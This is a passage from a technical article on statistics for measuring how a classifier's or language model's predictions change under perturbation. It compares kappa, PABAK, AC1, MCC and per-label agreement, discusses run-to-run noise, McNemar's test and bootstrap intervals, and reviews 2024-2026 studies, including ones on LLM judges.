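95/5 model: 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 = (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91

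Kappa, PABAK and AC1 are all 0.84 for the 50/50 model. For the 95/5 model, kappa falls to 0.16, PABAK stays at 0.84 and AC1 rises to 0.91.

### The case against kappa

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to the paradox that two raters can agree on almost every case and still get a low kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, but nearly all of those 53 had the same label and kappa was only 0.18. When the paper rearranged the data so that the 53 were split almost evenly between the two labels, kappa rose to 0.77.

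Gwet gives a theoretical version of the complaint. He considers two raters who are equally good at recognizing both labels and whose mistakes are unrelated. How often they agree then depends only on their skill and not on how common each label is. Suppose a model is right 96% of the time on positive texts and on negative ones, both before and after a perturbation. The two predictions agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.96² + 0.04², or 92.3%, of the texts. But kappa changes with the test set:

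| Share of texts that are negative | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.3% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 92.3% | 0.51 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 0.18 |

The model is equally good in all three rows. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, uses a similar calculation to show that kappa is almost always small when one label is rare, unless agreement is perfect. In a perturbation test, a model usually repeats many of its mistakes, so the kappas would be higher than in the table, but they would still depend on the label shares.

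Critics also object to how kappa defines chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes this definition as an "always guess" model. If two doctors call 95% of patients healthy because 95% of them are healthy, kappa counts most of their agreement as luck rather than expertise.

Gwet assumes instead that a rater either knows the correct label or tosses a coin. Two raters then agree by chance only when at least one is guessing, and they do so half the time. He estimates the amount of guessing from the label shares, because coin tosses push the shares towards 50/50. The estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 100% when the labels are evenly split and 0% when there is only one label. AC1's expected agreement is half of this. For the 95/5 model, guessing therefore affects an estimated 19% of the texts and produces chance agreement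 on 9.5%.

### What happens to the rare label

One argument for kappa is that it reflects changes in the rarer label. The 95/5 model originally labelled 50 texts negative, and only 10 of them keep that label after perturbation. Someone using the model to find complaints among mostly happy reviews would lose 40 of the 50 texts it had found and get 40 different ones instead. Kappa is low (0.16) because of these changes, while PABAK (0.84) and AC1 (0.91) remain high despite them.

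The same thing happens in the example Gwet uses to introduce the paradox. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them. One rater gives the rare label to two people and the other gives it to five, but they never give it to the same person. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers counterintuitive, and AC1 is 0.94. A study that needed the raters to find people with the rare label would have good reason to prefer the negative value.

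AC1 can also be high when predictions have nothing to do with the text. The random classifier that chooses "positive" 95% of the time has a kappa of 0, but its PABAK is 0.81 and its AC1 is 0.90. The 95/5 model has an AC1 of 0.91, so by this measure it is barely more stable than the random classifier.

Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that the two coefficients compare observed agreement with different quantities. For the 95/5 model, kappa compares it with 90.5%, the rate at which unrelated predictions with these label shares would agree, while AC1 compares it with 9.5%, the rate at which they would disagree. A researcher who replaces kappa with AC1 because kappa looks too low is therefore measuring something different.

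### Which idea of chance fits a perturbation

If a perturbation leaves some predictions intact and replaces the rest with random draws from the model's usual label shares, kappa equals the share left intact. For the 95/5 model, most random draws would be positive again, so it would take about 842 of them to produce 80 flips. The other 158 of the 1,000 predictions would be left intact, which gives a kappa of 0.16.

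If the perturbation instead replaces predictions with coin tosses, it takes only 160 replacements to produce 80 flips. The other 840 predictions survive, which matches the PABAK of 0.84. Each coefficient therefore gives the correct share of surviving predictions for one kind of damage.

The direction of the flips helps to distinguish coin tosses from random draws from the model's label shares. If coin tosses replaced 160 of the model's labels, about 152 of those labels would have been positive and 8 negative. Half would change, giving about 76 flips from positive to negative and 4 the other way. The 95/5 model has 40 flips in each direction, which fits random draws much better.

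The draws could also affect only part of the test set. Suppose 250 of the texts are borderline, including all 50 that the model originally labelled negative. If the perturbation redraws only those 250 labels, with a 20% chance of "negative", the expected result is again 40 flips in each direction. The other 750 texts are clearly positive and keep their labels. This scenario is more realistic, since Yu and colleagues found that flips on misspelled French came mostly from close decisions. Here the critics are right that at least three quarters of the predictions were unaffected, and the defenders are right that the model's negative labels became almost meaningless, but no single coefficient can express both facts.

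### Agreement on each label

One solution is to calculate agreement separately for each label. For any label,

agreement on the label = 2 × texts with the label both times / (texts with it before + texts with it after)

95/5 model, positive: 2 × 910 / (950 + 950) = 95.8%

95/5 model, negative: 2 × 10 / (50 + 50) = 20%

For the 50/50 model, agreement is 92% on both labels. Medical statisticians call this measure specific agreement. Its formula is the same as the F1 score's, with the original predictions in place of the answer key. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that when one label is rare, agreement on the common label largely determines overall agreement. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting specific agreement for each label as the most informative summary of a two-by-two table for clinicians.

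These figures still need to be compared with chance. Unrelated predictions with a 95/5 split would agree on 95% of positive labels and 5% of negative ones, so 95.8% is hardly better than chance. If we correct each figure for chance in the usual way, we get (0.958 − 0.95) / 0.05 for positive labels and (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.95 for negative ones. Both are 0.16, the same as kappa. The two corrected figures equal kappa in any two-label table in which the label shares don't change.

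Agreement on each label also helps explain Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox, in which kappa rises when the two raters' label shares differ more. Suppose all 80 flips go from positive to negative, so the model labels 130 texts negative after the perturbation. The table compares this case with the earlier ones.

| Case | Flip rate | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
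| 50/50, flips in both directions | 8% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |
| 95/5, flips in both directions | 8% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 20% |
| 95/5, flips only to negative | 8% | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 56% |
| 95/5, random labels both times | 9.5% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 5% |

Kappa is higher when the perturbation flips labels in only one direction, because all 50 original negative labels stay negative, even though 80 others become negative too. When the flips go both ways, only 10 of the 50 stay negative. AC1 is slightly lower with one-way flips, and PABAK is the same in both cases.

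Yamoah and colleagues' results show how much the choice of statistic can matter with real data. After training for the task, their model agreed with the human decision on 86.4% of the abstracts. For the same results, they report a kappa of 0.045, a PABAK of 0.728 and an AC1 of 0.843. Agreement was 92.7% on "exclude" and 5.2% on "include".

They call the AC1 strong and say that its correction for chance doesn't depend on the label shares, but it does, since *p* appears in the formula. The counts are more useful than the coefficients. The model selected 1,154 abstracts, including 31 of the 34 that belonged in the review. A researcher who read only the selected abstracts would avoid 86% of the reading and miss three studies, which may be worthwhile despite the kappa of 0.045.

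### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

The accuracy drop has the same problem when one label dominates. If all of the 95/5 model's original predictions were correct, its accuracy falls from 100% to 92%. A reader can't tell from an 8-point drop that the model now misses most of the negative texts.

Balanced accuracy makes this visible. It is the average of the model's recall on each label, where recall is the share of texts with that correct label that the model gets right:

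recall on positive texts = 910 / 950 = 95.8%

recall on negative texts = 10 / 50 = 20%

balanced accuracy = (95.8% + 20%) / 2 = 57.9%

Balanced accuracy therefore falls by about 42 points, compared with 8 points for the 50/50 model. A classifier that ignores the text has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the 95/5 model has lost 84% of its advantage over guessing. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls this measure macro recall. Of the metrics he compares, it is the only one in standard use that stays the same when the mix of correct labels changes but the model's performance on each label doesn't. He suggests reporting it alongside accuracy, plus the recall on each label if there are only a few.

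However, balanced accuracy corrects for imbalance in the correct labels, so it doesn't help when only the model's predictions are imbalanced. On a test set with 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, it equals ordinary accuracy. Suppose the 95/5 model labels 50 of these reviews negative, all correctly, which gives it an accuracy of 55%. The perturbation then changes 40 of those predictions to positive and 40 others from positive to negative. If the new negative predictions are all correct, accuracy and balanced accuracy both stay at 55%. If they are all wrong, both fall to 47%. Kappa between the original and perturbed predictions is 0.16 in either case.

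### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Some researchers replace kappa with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which has a reputation for coping with rare labels. It has the same numerator as kappa but a different denominator. With *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* as the shares of label *i* before and after the perturbation,

MCC = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / √[(1 − Σpᵢ²)(1 − Σqᵢ²)]

If the label shares don't change, MCC's denominator is one minus expected agreement, and MCC equals kappa. The 95/5 model therefore has an MCC of 0.16. When all 80 flips go from positive to negative, MCC is 0.59 and kappa is 0.52. Opitz shows that the two always have the same sign and that MCC is never closer to zero than kappa. He also shows that both depend on how common the labels are, so switching from kappa to MCC doesn't avoid the paradox.

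Kappa and MCC don't protect rare labels when researchers use them to choose a classifier, even though a model that loses those labels can get a low score. Holzmann and Klar (2024) found this in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*. In a simulation, they repeatedly picked the decision threshold that gave the highest MCC against the correct labels. When 30% of the cases belonged to the rarer class, the chosen classifier detected 77% of that class. When only 1% did, it detected 32%, although the two classes were no harder to tell apart. They also prove that kappa has the same tendency. An experimenter who wants a model to keep finding rare cases should therefore check the recall on those cases, even if kappa or MCC is high.

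### What researchers reported in 2026

Researchers who measure agreement between annotators or model judges haven't settled on one way to handle a dominant label. James describes AC1 as more stable than kappa when labels are lopsided and notes that some NLP studies report both. James also advises researchers to report label frequencies and confidence intervals. The S coefficient doesn't depend on label shares, which James treats as a limitation, although kappa's critics like PABAK for the same property.

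*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) compares language models with people at judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query, using AC1 as the main measure. In its two datasets, 27% and 15% of the passages were relevant. Mohtadi and Demartini clustered similar query-passage pairs to find where models and people disagreed, and in many clusters the labels were nearly all the same. Kappa fell towards zero in those clusters, while AC1 continued to vary.

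That makes AC1 look more informative, but it can also hide the errors such a study is meant to find. Suppose people judge five of a cluster's 100 pairs relevant, and a model judges none relevant. Kappa is 0, but AC1 is 0.95, even though the model has missed all five.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) does not report kappa. The paper studies whether model judges favour answers that display citations, and two people checked the pairs of answers in its benchmark. For one set of 200 pairs, it reports a raw agreement of 92%, a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918, which is almost the same as for the 95/5 model. Both annotators called 183 pairs equivalent. On the other 17, where at least one annotator saw a difference, they gave the same answer only once. If the task had two labels, kappa would be between 0.07 and 0.10. Leaving it out does little harm here, because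 the purpose was to confirm that most pairs were equivalent, but PABAK and AC1 would be poor evidence that people can recognize the pairs that differ.

These two studies compare people with models or with one another, and neither compares a model's predictions before and after a perturbation. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, come much closer. They asked six language models to judge chatbot responses on criteria such as safety and refusal, then repeated the test with paraphrased and translated versions of the responses. They report raw agreement next to Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same weakness as kappa when one label dominates. The table shows how consistently four of the judges decided whether paraphrased advice was safe:

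| Judge | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 98.9% | 0.13 |
| Command-A | 98.4% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 0.65 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict most often but had the highest alpha. The expected disagreement calculated from these figures suggests that Haiku gave its less common verdict about a third of the time, while Command-A did so less than 1% of the time. Command-A and Gemma-3-27B had almost the same raw agreement, but Gemma's rare verdicts were more likely to stay the same after a paraphrase.

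Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that high raw agreement with a low alpha reflects a dominant label rather than real reliability. They also warn that alpha can be misleadingly low in such cases, as one of their own results shows. When Command-A judged whether 300 responses in six languages were refusals, raw agreement was 99.89% and alpha was 0.00, exactly what one deviating verdict among 1,800 would produce. If that verdict had matched the others, alpha would have been undefined. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same raw agreement, 99.88%, but an alpha of 0.86, probably because it identified a few refusals and mostly did so in every language. Reporting the number of rare labels behind each alpha would have made clear that an alpha of zero means little when it rests on a single verdict.

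The paraphrases also didn't all preserve the label. Some made the advice more enthusiastic and others more cautious, which could reasonably change a judge's view of whether it was safe.

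## Separating the effect of the perturbation from noise

Model B changes its label on 280 of the 1,000 film reviews after the perturbation. Some of those labels might have changed anyway, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer to the same text. A different set of 1,000 reviews would also have produced a somewhat different count. An experimenter can measure the variation between runs by repeating a run, and can use a significance test or a confidence interval to account for the limited number of reviews.

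### Running the same text twice

Much of the variation comes from sampling, in which the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but small differences can remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. That order can depend on how many requests a server handles together or which calculation routines it loads when it starts. If the top two answers are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can change the prediction.

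The control is to run the model twice on the original texts with the same settings, then compare the share of labels that change with the flip rate between original and altered texts. If Model B changed 270 labels between two runs on identical reviews, its 280 flips after perturbation would be little evidence against its robustness, but if it changed only five, the perturbation would be responsible for nearly all 280.

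Noise raises the flip rate and lowers kappa, but on average it adds nothing to the accuracy drop. Two runs on identical text have the same expected accuracy, so noise alone should change about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. It is therefore an unlikely explanation for Model A's 20 flips, which all went from right to wrong.

### Why subtraction is only approximate

The obvious next step is to subtract the repeat-run disagreement from the flip rate. Suppose a model labels a review positive with probability *a* in its original form and *b* in its altered form, and each run is independent. Then

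flip rate = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

repeat-run disagreement = 2a(1 − a)

difference = (b − a)(1 − 2a)

The difference depends on how undecided the model was to begin with:

| Positive on original text | Positive on altered text | Flip rate | Repeat-run disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 32% | −12 points |

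In the middle row, the perturbation changes the model's answer from a 50/50 split to certainty, but subtraction shows no effect. In the last row, the perturbation makes the model more certain, and subtraction gives a negative result.

Running the altered texts twice as well gives a better comparison. The experimenter can then subtract the average of the two repeat-run disagreements from the disagreement between the original and altered texts. The expected result is (a − b)², which is zero only when the perturbation leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is 0.25 in the middle row and 0.04 in the other two. This method detects an effect that subtracting only the original texts' repeat-run disagreement can miss, but the result isn't the share of flips that the perturbation caused.

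Subtraction can also fail without any sampling. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies quantized reward models, which score replies so that a program can pick the better one. It treats quantization as a random shift in the gap between two scores, and the choice flips when the shift is large enough to reverse the gap. In all 30 settings tested, at least 88.9% of flips were on comparisons where the gap was less than twice the typical shift. (The theory works less well for language-model judges, one of which flipped 37.6% of its choices against a predicted 23.6%.)

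If a server restart and a typo both shift the gap, together they can flip an answer that neither would flip alone, or they can cancel out. Yu and colleagues found that typos mostly flip close decisions, so noise and typos probably affect many of the same texts.

### Repeat-run disagreement in practice

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured the noise from restarting the server for Clef and Clef-flash, two decision models, which choose from a list of options without writing out an answer. Restarting changed none of Clef-flash's decisions at 16 bits per number, 5 at 8 bits and 20 at 4 bits. It changed 4 of Clef's decisions at 16 bits and 22 at 4 bits. Compression to 4 bits changed 139 of Clef-flash's decisions and 136 of Clef's, so the restart noise at 4 bits was roughly a seventh of the effect they wanted to measure.

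A single repeat run may not be enough to measure noise. In one four-bit comparison, the second and third starts of the server differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22. The total number of flips also wasn't the sum of the flips from each source. Clef-flash's eight-bit version differed from a reference run on 47 decisions. The count rose to 51 when it was compared with a 16-bit version on the same serving software, which should have removed one source of noise.

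In *Sirius-Tiamat*, a paper on compressing the 421-million-parameter decision model Laya, Khan and Tiwari (2026) found no such noise in the uncompressed model. They processed the texts one at a time, in batches of 4 and 64, and in reverse order. None of the 2,294 decisions changed, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0.17% for the flip rate. They also repeated 35 earlier tests, including tests of compressed versions, and got the same flip counts.

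All the batch tests used one graphics processor and one version of the software, so Khan and Tiwari call their result a lower bound on the noise that a change of software would add. For comparison, rounding Laya's weights to four bits changed 253 decisions.

Neither study provides much information about chat models that write out their reasoning. A small difference early in a long answer can change everything after it, and sampling adds more variation. When Barrie and colleagues ran the same prompt 30 times, agreement between runs depended on the task, so an experimenter has to measure it with the model, software and texts used in the perturbation test.

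### Flip rates at zero strength

*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) reports that four small language models, tested on multiple-choice questions, often had flip rates above 20% for edits of "zero strength". These rates don't necessarily show that the models are very noisy, because a zero-strength edit can still change the text.

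GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question to include a mistake, and Gemini 3 Flash rated the strength of the edit from 0 to 3. A rating of 0 means the edit either kept the meaning the same or was too small to interfere with the reasoning behind the model's original answer. One question compared the masses of a litre of feathers and a litre of iron nails. The edit changed the nails to two litres and received a 0, because the feathers are still lighter. The model had answered the original question correctly, but after the edit it said the feathers were heavier.

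That is a real failure, but the edit changed a fact, so it tests more than sensitivity to wording. Other edits rated 0 may have deserved a higher rating, because the judge had instructions to choose the lower one when unsure. The judge also compared each edit with the model's own reasoning, which could be wrong. An edit rated 0 may therefore still have changed the correct answer.

Noise probably explains little of the 20%. Le and colleagues took the most probable option letter instead of sampling an answer. When they edited the model's written reasoning instead of the question, zero-strength edits almost never changed the answer. This evidence is indirect, because the options are probably less likely to be nearly tied when the input already includes an argument for one of them. The original answers also came from an earlier study, which may have used different software. A second run on the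 unedited questions would have measured the noise directly, but Le and colleagues don't report one.

### McNemar's test for the accuracy drop

Even a model with no variation between runs gives results that depend on the choice of texts. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether an accuracy drop is larger than chance would easily produce. It ignores texts that the model gets right both times or wrong both times. If the perturbation has no net effect, each remaining text is equally likely to have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The test statistic is

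(right-to-wrong − wrong-to-right)² / (right-to-wrong + wrong-to-right)

and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

Model A: (20 − 0)² / 20 = 20

Model B: (150 − 130)² / 280 = 1.4

Both models lose 2 percentage points, but only Model A's loss is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.1 to 2.9 points for Model A and from −1.3 to 5.3 points for Model B. Model B's many flips in both directions make its net loss harder to estimate. (With as few flips as Model A has, statisticians usually calculate the probability exactly. The chance of 20 flips all going the same way is about two in a million.)

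Neither drop would be significant in a test that treats the original and altered reviews as two separate samples, because such a test uses only the two accuracies, 80% and 78%. A non-significant result on McNemar's test doesn't mean that predictions are stable, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

### Bootstrap intervals for flip rate and kappa

The experimenter can use a paired bootstrap to estimate how precise a flip rate or kappa is. She draws 1,000 reviews at random from her 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping each review's two predictions together, then recalculates the measure. She repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

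The intervals in the table come from standard large-sample formulas and should be close to bootstrap intervals. The table includes the two models from the discussion of dominant labels, which have the same number of flips but different label shares.

| Model | Flip rate | 95% interval | Kappa | Standard error of kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 1.1% to 2.9% | 0.96 | 0.009 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
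| Model B | 28% | 25.2% to 30.8% | 0.44 | 0.028 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 50/50 model | 8% | 6.3% to 9.7% | 0.84 | 0.017 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| 95/5 model | 8% | 6.3% to 9.7% | 0.16 | 0.055 | 0.05 to 0.27 |

The 50/50 and 95/5 models have equally precise flip rates, but the standard error of kappa is more than three times as large for the 95/5 model. Only 10 texts keep the rare label after perturbation, and a few more or fewer would change that model's kappa considerably. The experimenter would need about 10,000 texts to estimate this kappa as precisely as 1,000 texts allow for the 50/50 model.

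These intervals measure only the uncertainty from the choice of texts. If a server restart shifts many predictions at once, resampling the texts from one pair of runs won't reveal it.

### When the same items appear many times

A test can also look more precise than it is if it counts the same items repeatedly. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested models that find a button or text box in a screenshot. They perturbed screen images instead of text, but the same statistics apply. They gave three models the same 390 tasks, with two types of instruction and with or without written reasoning. These 12 combinations produced 4,680 pairs of predictions for each perturbation.

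Changing the visual style of the pages flipped 698 predictions between right and wrong, of which 378 got worse and 320 got better. A plain McNemar test on these totals gives

(378 − 320)² / 698 = 4.8

This is above 3.84, yet Wang and colleagues report no significant net change. They ran McNemar's test separately on each of the 12 combinations, with a standard correction that slightly lowers the statistic, and only one result was significant. They didn't describe a test of the totals. The correction doesn't explain the discrepancy, since it would lower the pooled statistic only to 4.7.

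The plain test on the totals assumes 4,680 independent pairs, but each task appears in 12 of them. If the new style makes a button hard to recognize, several models may miss it, and the test would count one screenshot as several pieces of evidence. The three models also descend from the same model, which makes shared mistakes more likely. If the changes on a task have an average correlation of *r* between combinations, the statistic should be divided by 1 + 11*r*. A correlation of just over 0.02 would reduce the statistic from 4.8 to below the threshold.

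Separate tests avoid this problem but can miss small effects. With about 58 flips per combination, a net loss has to reach 16 of the 390 tasks, or about 4 percentage points, to be significant after correction. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points under the style change. The style change may therefore have caused a small loss, but these results don't establish that it did.

The evidence is much stronger for zooming the page out to 70%, which made 485 predictions worse and 241 better. The pooled statistic is 82. If all 12 combinations had changed together on every task, we would need to divide it by 12, but the result, 6.8, would still be significant. Nine of the 12 separate tests were also significant.

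A better analysis of the style change would bootstrap the 390 tasks, keeping all 12 pairs for each task together. Text studies that make several altered copies of each item need the same precaution. For example, Golsefid's 4,473 altered maths problems came from 100 originals.

### Copied answers and unequal accuracies

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) apply the bootstrap to error consistency, which is kappa computed on whether each answer is right or wrong. They also interpret kappa as the share of answers that one classifier copies from another, which corresponds to the share of predictions that survive a perturbation. As before, the two are equal when the label shares match.

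When the label shares differ, kappa also depends on the mismatch. With *pᵢ* as the share of label *i* before the perturbation and *qᵢ* as the share afterwards,

kappa = share copied × (1 − Σpᵢ²) / (1 − Σpᵢqᵢ)

This explains the kappa of 0.62 in the earlier example, where a perturbation set a random fifth of the labels to negative. Four fifths of the labels survived and the mismatch factor was 0.77, so kappa was 0.80 × 0.77 ≈ 0.62.

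For error consistency, the labels are right and wrong, so the mismatch comes from unequal accuracies. When a model's accuracy fell from 98% to 96% and no wrong answers became right, its error consistency was only 0.66. By Klein and colleagues' formula, about 98% of its right-or-wrong results were copied, so the low score came almost entirely from the mismatch factor, which was 0.67.

Unequal accuracies also limit how high error consistency can be. If accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the maximum is 0.40. If it falls by the same 30 points from 95% to 65%, the maximum is 0.18. If either run is perfect while the other contains errors, error consistency is 0. A researcher who keeps only the texts that a model originally got right will therefore get 0 whether the perturbation makes one answer wrong or half of them.

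The mismatch factor disappears if the original run has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which Klein and colleagues recommend for the reference classifier. For planning experiments in general, they suggest a less strict target of around 75% accuracy, and no more than 90%, with at least 1,000 trials.

Their simulations show why so many trials are necessary. With a true error consistency of 0.5 and 400 trials, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide. When classifiers are accurate and samples are small, the bootstrap also tends to give values that are too low, because some resamples contain no errors from one of the classifiers and score 0. Model B has enough reviews and errors to limit both problems. Its error consistency is 0.16, with an interval of about 0.09 to 0.23, so its mistakes before and after the perturbation are weakly related.

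Klein and colleagues then reanalysed a benchmark that ranks 52 image-recognition networks by their error consistency with people. People still agreed more with one another than with the networks, but every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original ranking and the bootstrapped ones was 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order. Klein and colleagues give 88%, which is the correlation itself. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with the brain, any of the top ten networks could have been the second most consistent with people.

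## Comparing values across tasks

A model that labels film reviews chooses between two answers, while one that takes a multiple-choice exam usually chooses among four. To compare how much typos affect the two tasks, an experimenter needs a measure whose values mean the same thing in both. The flip rate isn't such a measure, because a model that guesses at random changes half its answers on the reviews and three quarters on the exam. Many researchers hope that correcting for chance solves the problem.

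*Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) suggests Cohen's kappa for comparing two models tested on different datasets. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) used it this way in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, where they trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers to 19 benchmarks from surface features of the questions, mainly single words and word pairs. They chose kappa because the benchmarks had between two and seven possible labels, so an accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing on some and much better on others.

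*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* uses a version of kappa that it calls "dataset-agnostic". This version replaces raw agreement with the weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 score of each label in proportion to how common the label is. Its chance level is the score of a model that picks labels at random in their correct proportions. Correcting for chance can change which classifier ranks higher. In one comparison, a classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels had an F1 of 0.809, and one trained on human labels had 0.813. After correction, the GPT-4o-trained classifier scored 0.551 and the human-trained one 0.475.

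However, this version doesn't have a fixed zero. A classifier that labels every text positive scores 0.18 if 90% of the texts are positive and −0.33 if half are, whereas its ordinary kappa is 0 in both cases.

Both papers compare predictions with correct labels. A perturbation test instead compares a model's predictions on the original text with its predictions on the perturbed text. The share of each label in both sets therefore depends on the model, and the perturbation can change the shares in the second set.

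### The same agreement with more labels

The correction does remove the effect of the number of labels when a model uses them all equally often. With *k* labels, kappa is then the same as the S coefficient:

kappa = 1 − flip rate × k / (k − 1)

The table shows the result for a raw agreement of 80%. The last column uses the earlier argument that kappa gives the share of predictions that survive when a perturbation redraws the rest at random.

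| Number of labels | Expected agreement | Kappa | Answers redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 | 40% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.70 | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.73 | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.78 | 22% |

If typos make a model pick at random between two labels, it will still repeat its original answer half the time, so a 20% flip rate implies more disruption with two labels than with ten. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, which makes it the better measure of how much the typos disturbed the model. The flip rate better describes what users see, because one answer in five changes for them regardless of the number of labels.

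Kappa also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the labels. Suppose a model sorts reviews equally often into four classes (very negative, negative, positive and very positive) and 20% of its predictions flip. Kappa is 0.73. If every flip was between "positive" and "very positive" or between the two negative classes, merging each pair raises kappa to 1. If every flip crossed from positive to negative or back, merging lowers it to 0.60. So two papers can report different values for the same task and predictions. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* mentions that the number of categories influences kappa and warns that researchers can't reliably compare kappa values across studies.

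### When a perturbation shifts the label shares

If a model labels half the texts positive before a perturbation and 70% positive afterwards, at least 20% of its predictions must have changed. Kappa therefore can't reach 1. As *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) explains, Cohen himself gave the upper limit in 1960. For each label, take the smaller of its two shares, add these up, and use the total as the raw agreement:

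highest raw agreement = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8

expected agreement = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

highest kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60

The limit depends on both the initial shares and how much they change. In the table, a perturbation replaces a random fraction of a model's answers with a single label, "positive" in the first task and "negative" in the second.

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
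| Positive before | 50% | 90% |
| Positive after | 70% | 70% |
| Answers overwritten | 40% | 22% |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Kappa is at its upper limit in each task, but it is lower in the second, even though the perturbation overwrote only about half as many answers there. An experimenter who reads kappa as the share of predictions that survived would rank the two tasks in the wrong order.

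Cohen recommended dividing kappa by its highest possible value when describing how strong an agreement is. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) observes that researchers seem to have largely forgotten this advice. It may be better not to follow it for perturbation tests, because both tasks in the table would score 1 after the division even though one answer in five changed.

*Not All the Same* (2024), a study of how to estimate similarity between video games, reports how far each kappa falls below its maximum instead of dividing kappa by that maximum. It also reports two simpler figures, quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement. In a perturbation test, quantity disagreement is the part of the flip rate that the change in label shares makes unavoidable, and allocation disagreement is the rest. Both tasks in the table have a quantity disagreement of 20% and an allocation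 disagreement of 0%. Model B has 0% and 28%, because the typos change which reviews it calls positive but not how many. These figures are more informative about the damage than kappa divided by its maximum, though they don't correct for the number of labels.

### Combining two tasks in one score

Merging a model's predictions from several tasks into one table to get a single score can produce a high kappa even when the predictions have nothing to do with the texts. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions in each of two tasks. It answers at random, both before and after perturbation, but answers "yes" 90% of the time in one task and 10% in the other.

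| | Yes both times | Changed | No both times | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "yes" task | 810 | 180 | 10 | 82% | 0 |
| Mostly "no" task | 10 | 180 | 810 | 82% | 0 |
| Merged | 820 | 360 | 820 | 50% | 0.64 |

Raw agreement is 82% in every row. The merged table has equal numbers of "yes" and "no", which lowers expected agreement to 50% and raises kappa to 0.64. This kappa shows only that the model answers the two tasks differently.

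Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, discuss two other ways of combining kappas, for studies where two people can assign several categories to each item. One is to calculate a kappa for each category and average them. The other is to average the raw agreements and average the expected agreements, then apply the kappa formula once. Both methods give the correct answer of 0 for the two tasks above.

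The methods differ when one label dominates only some of the tasks. Earlier, 8% of flips gave a kappa of 0.84 for a model with a 50/50 split and 0.16 for one with a 95/5 split. If those were two tasks for one model, the average kappa would be 0.50. Averaging the agreements first gives

(0.92 − 0.7025) / (1 − 0.7025) = 0.73

Moons and Vandervieren cite a simulation in which this second method almost always came closer to the true kappa. The method also works when a model gives every text in one task the same label, which leaves that task's own kappa undefined. But the simulation was about categories rather than separate tasks. A reader also can't tell from either 0.50 or 0.73 that the model nearly always kept its labels in one task and lost most of its rare labels in the other.

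### Two baselines for chance

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from the labels a model used. A simpler method, also used in PABAK and the S coefficient, assumes that a guessing model would choose every option equally often. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use this method to check whether a model's evaluations agree with its own outputs. For example, they ask a model for an instance of a concept, then ask it whether the instance is valid.

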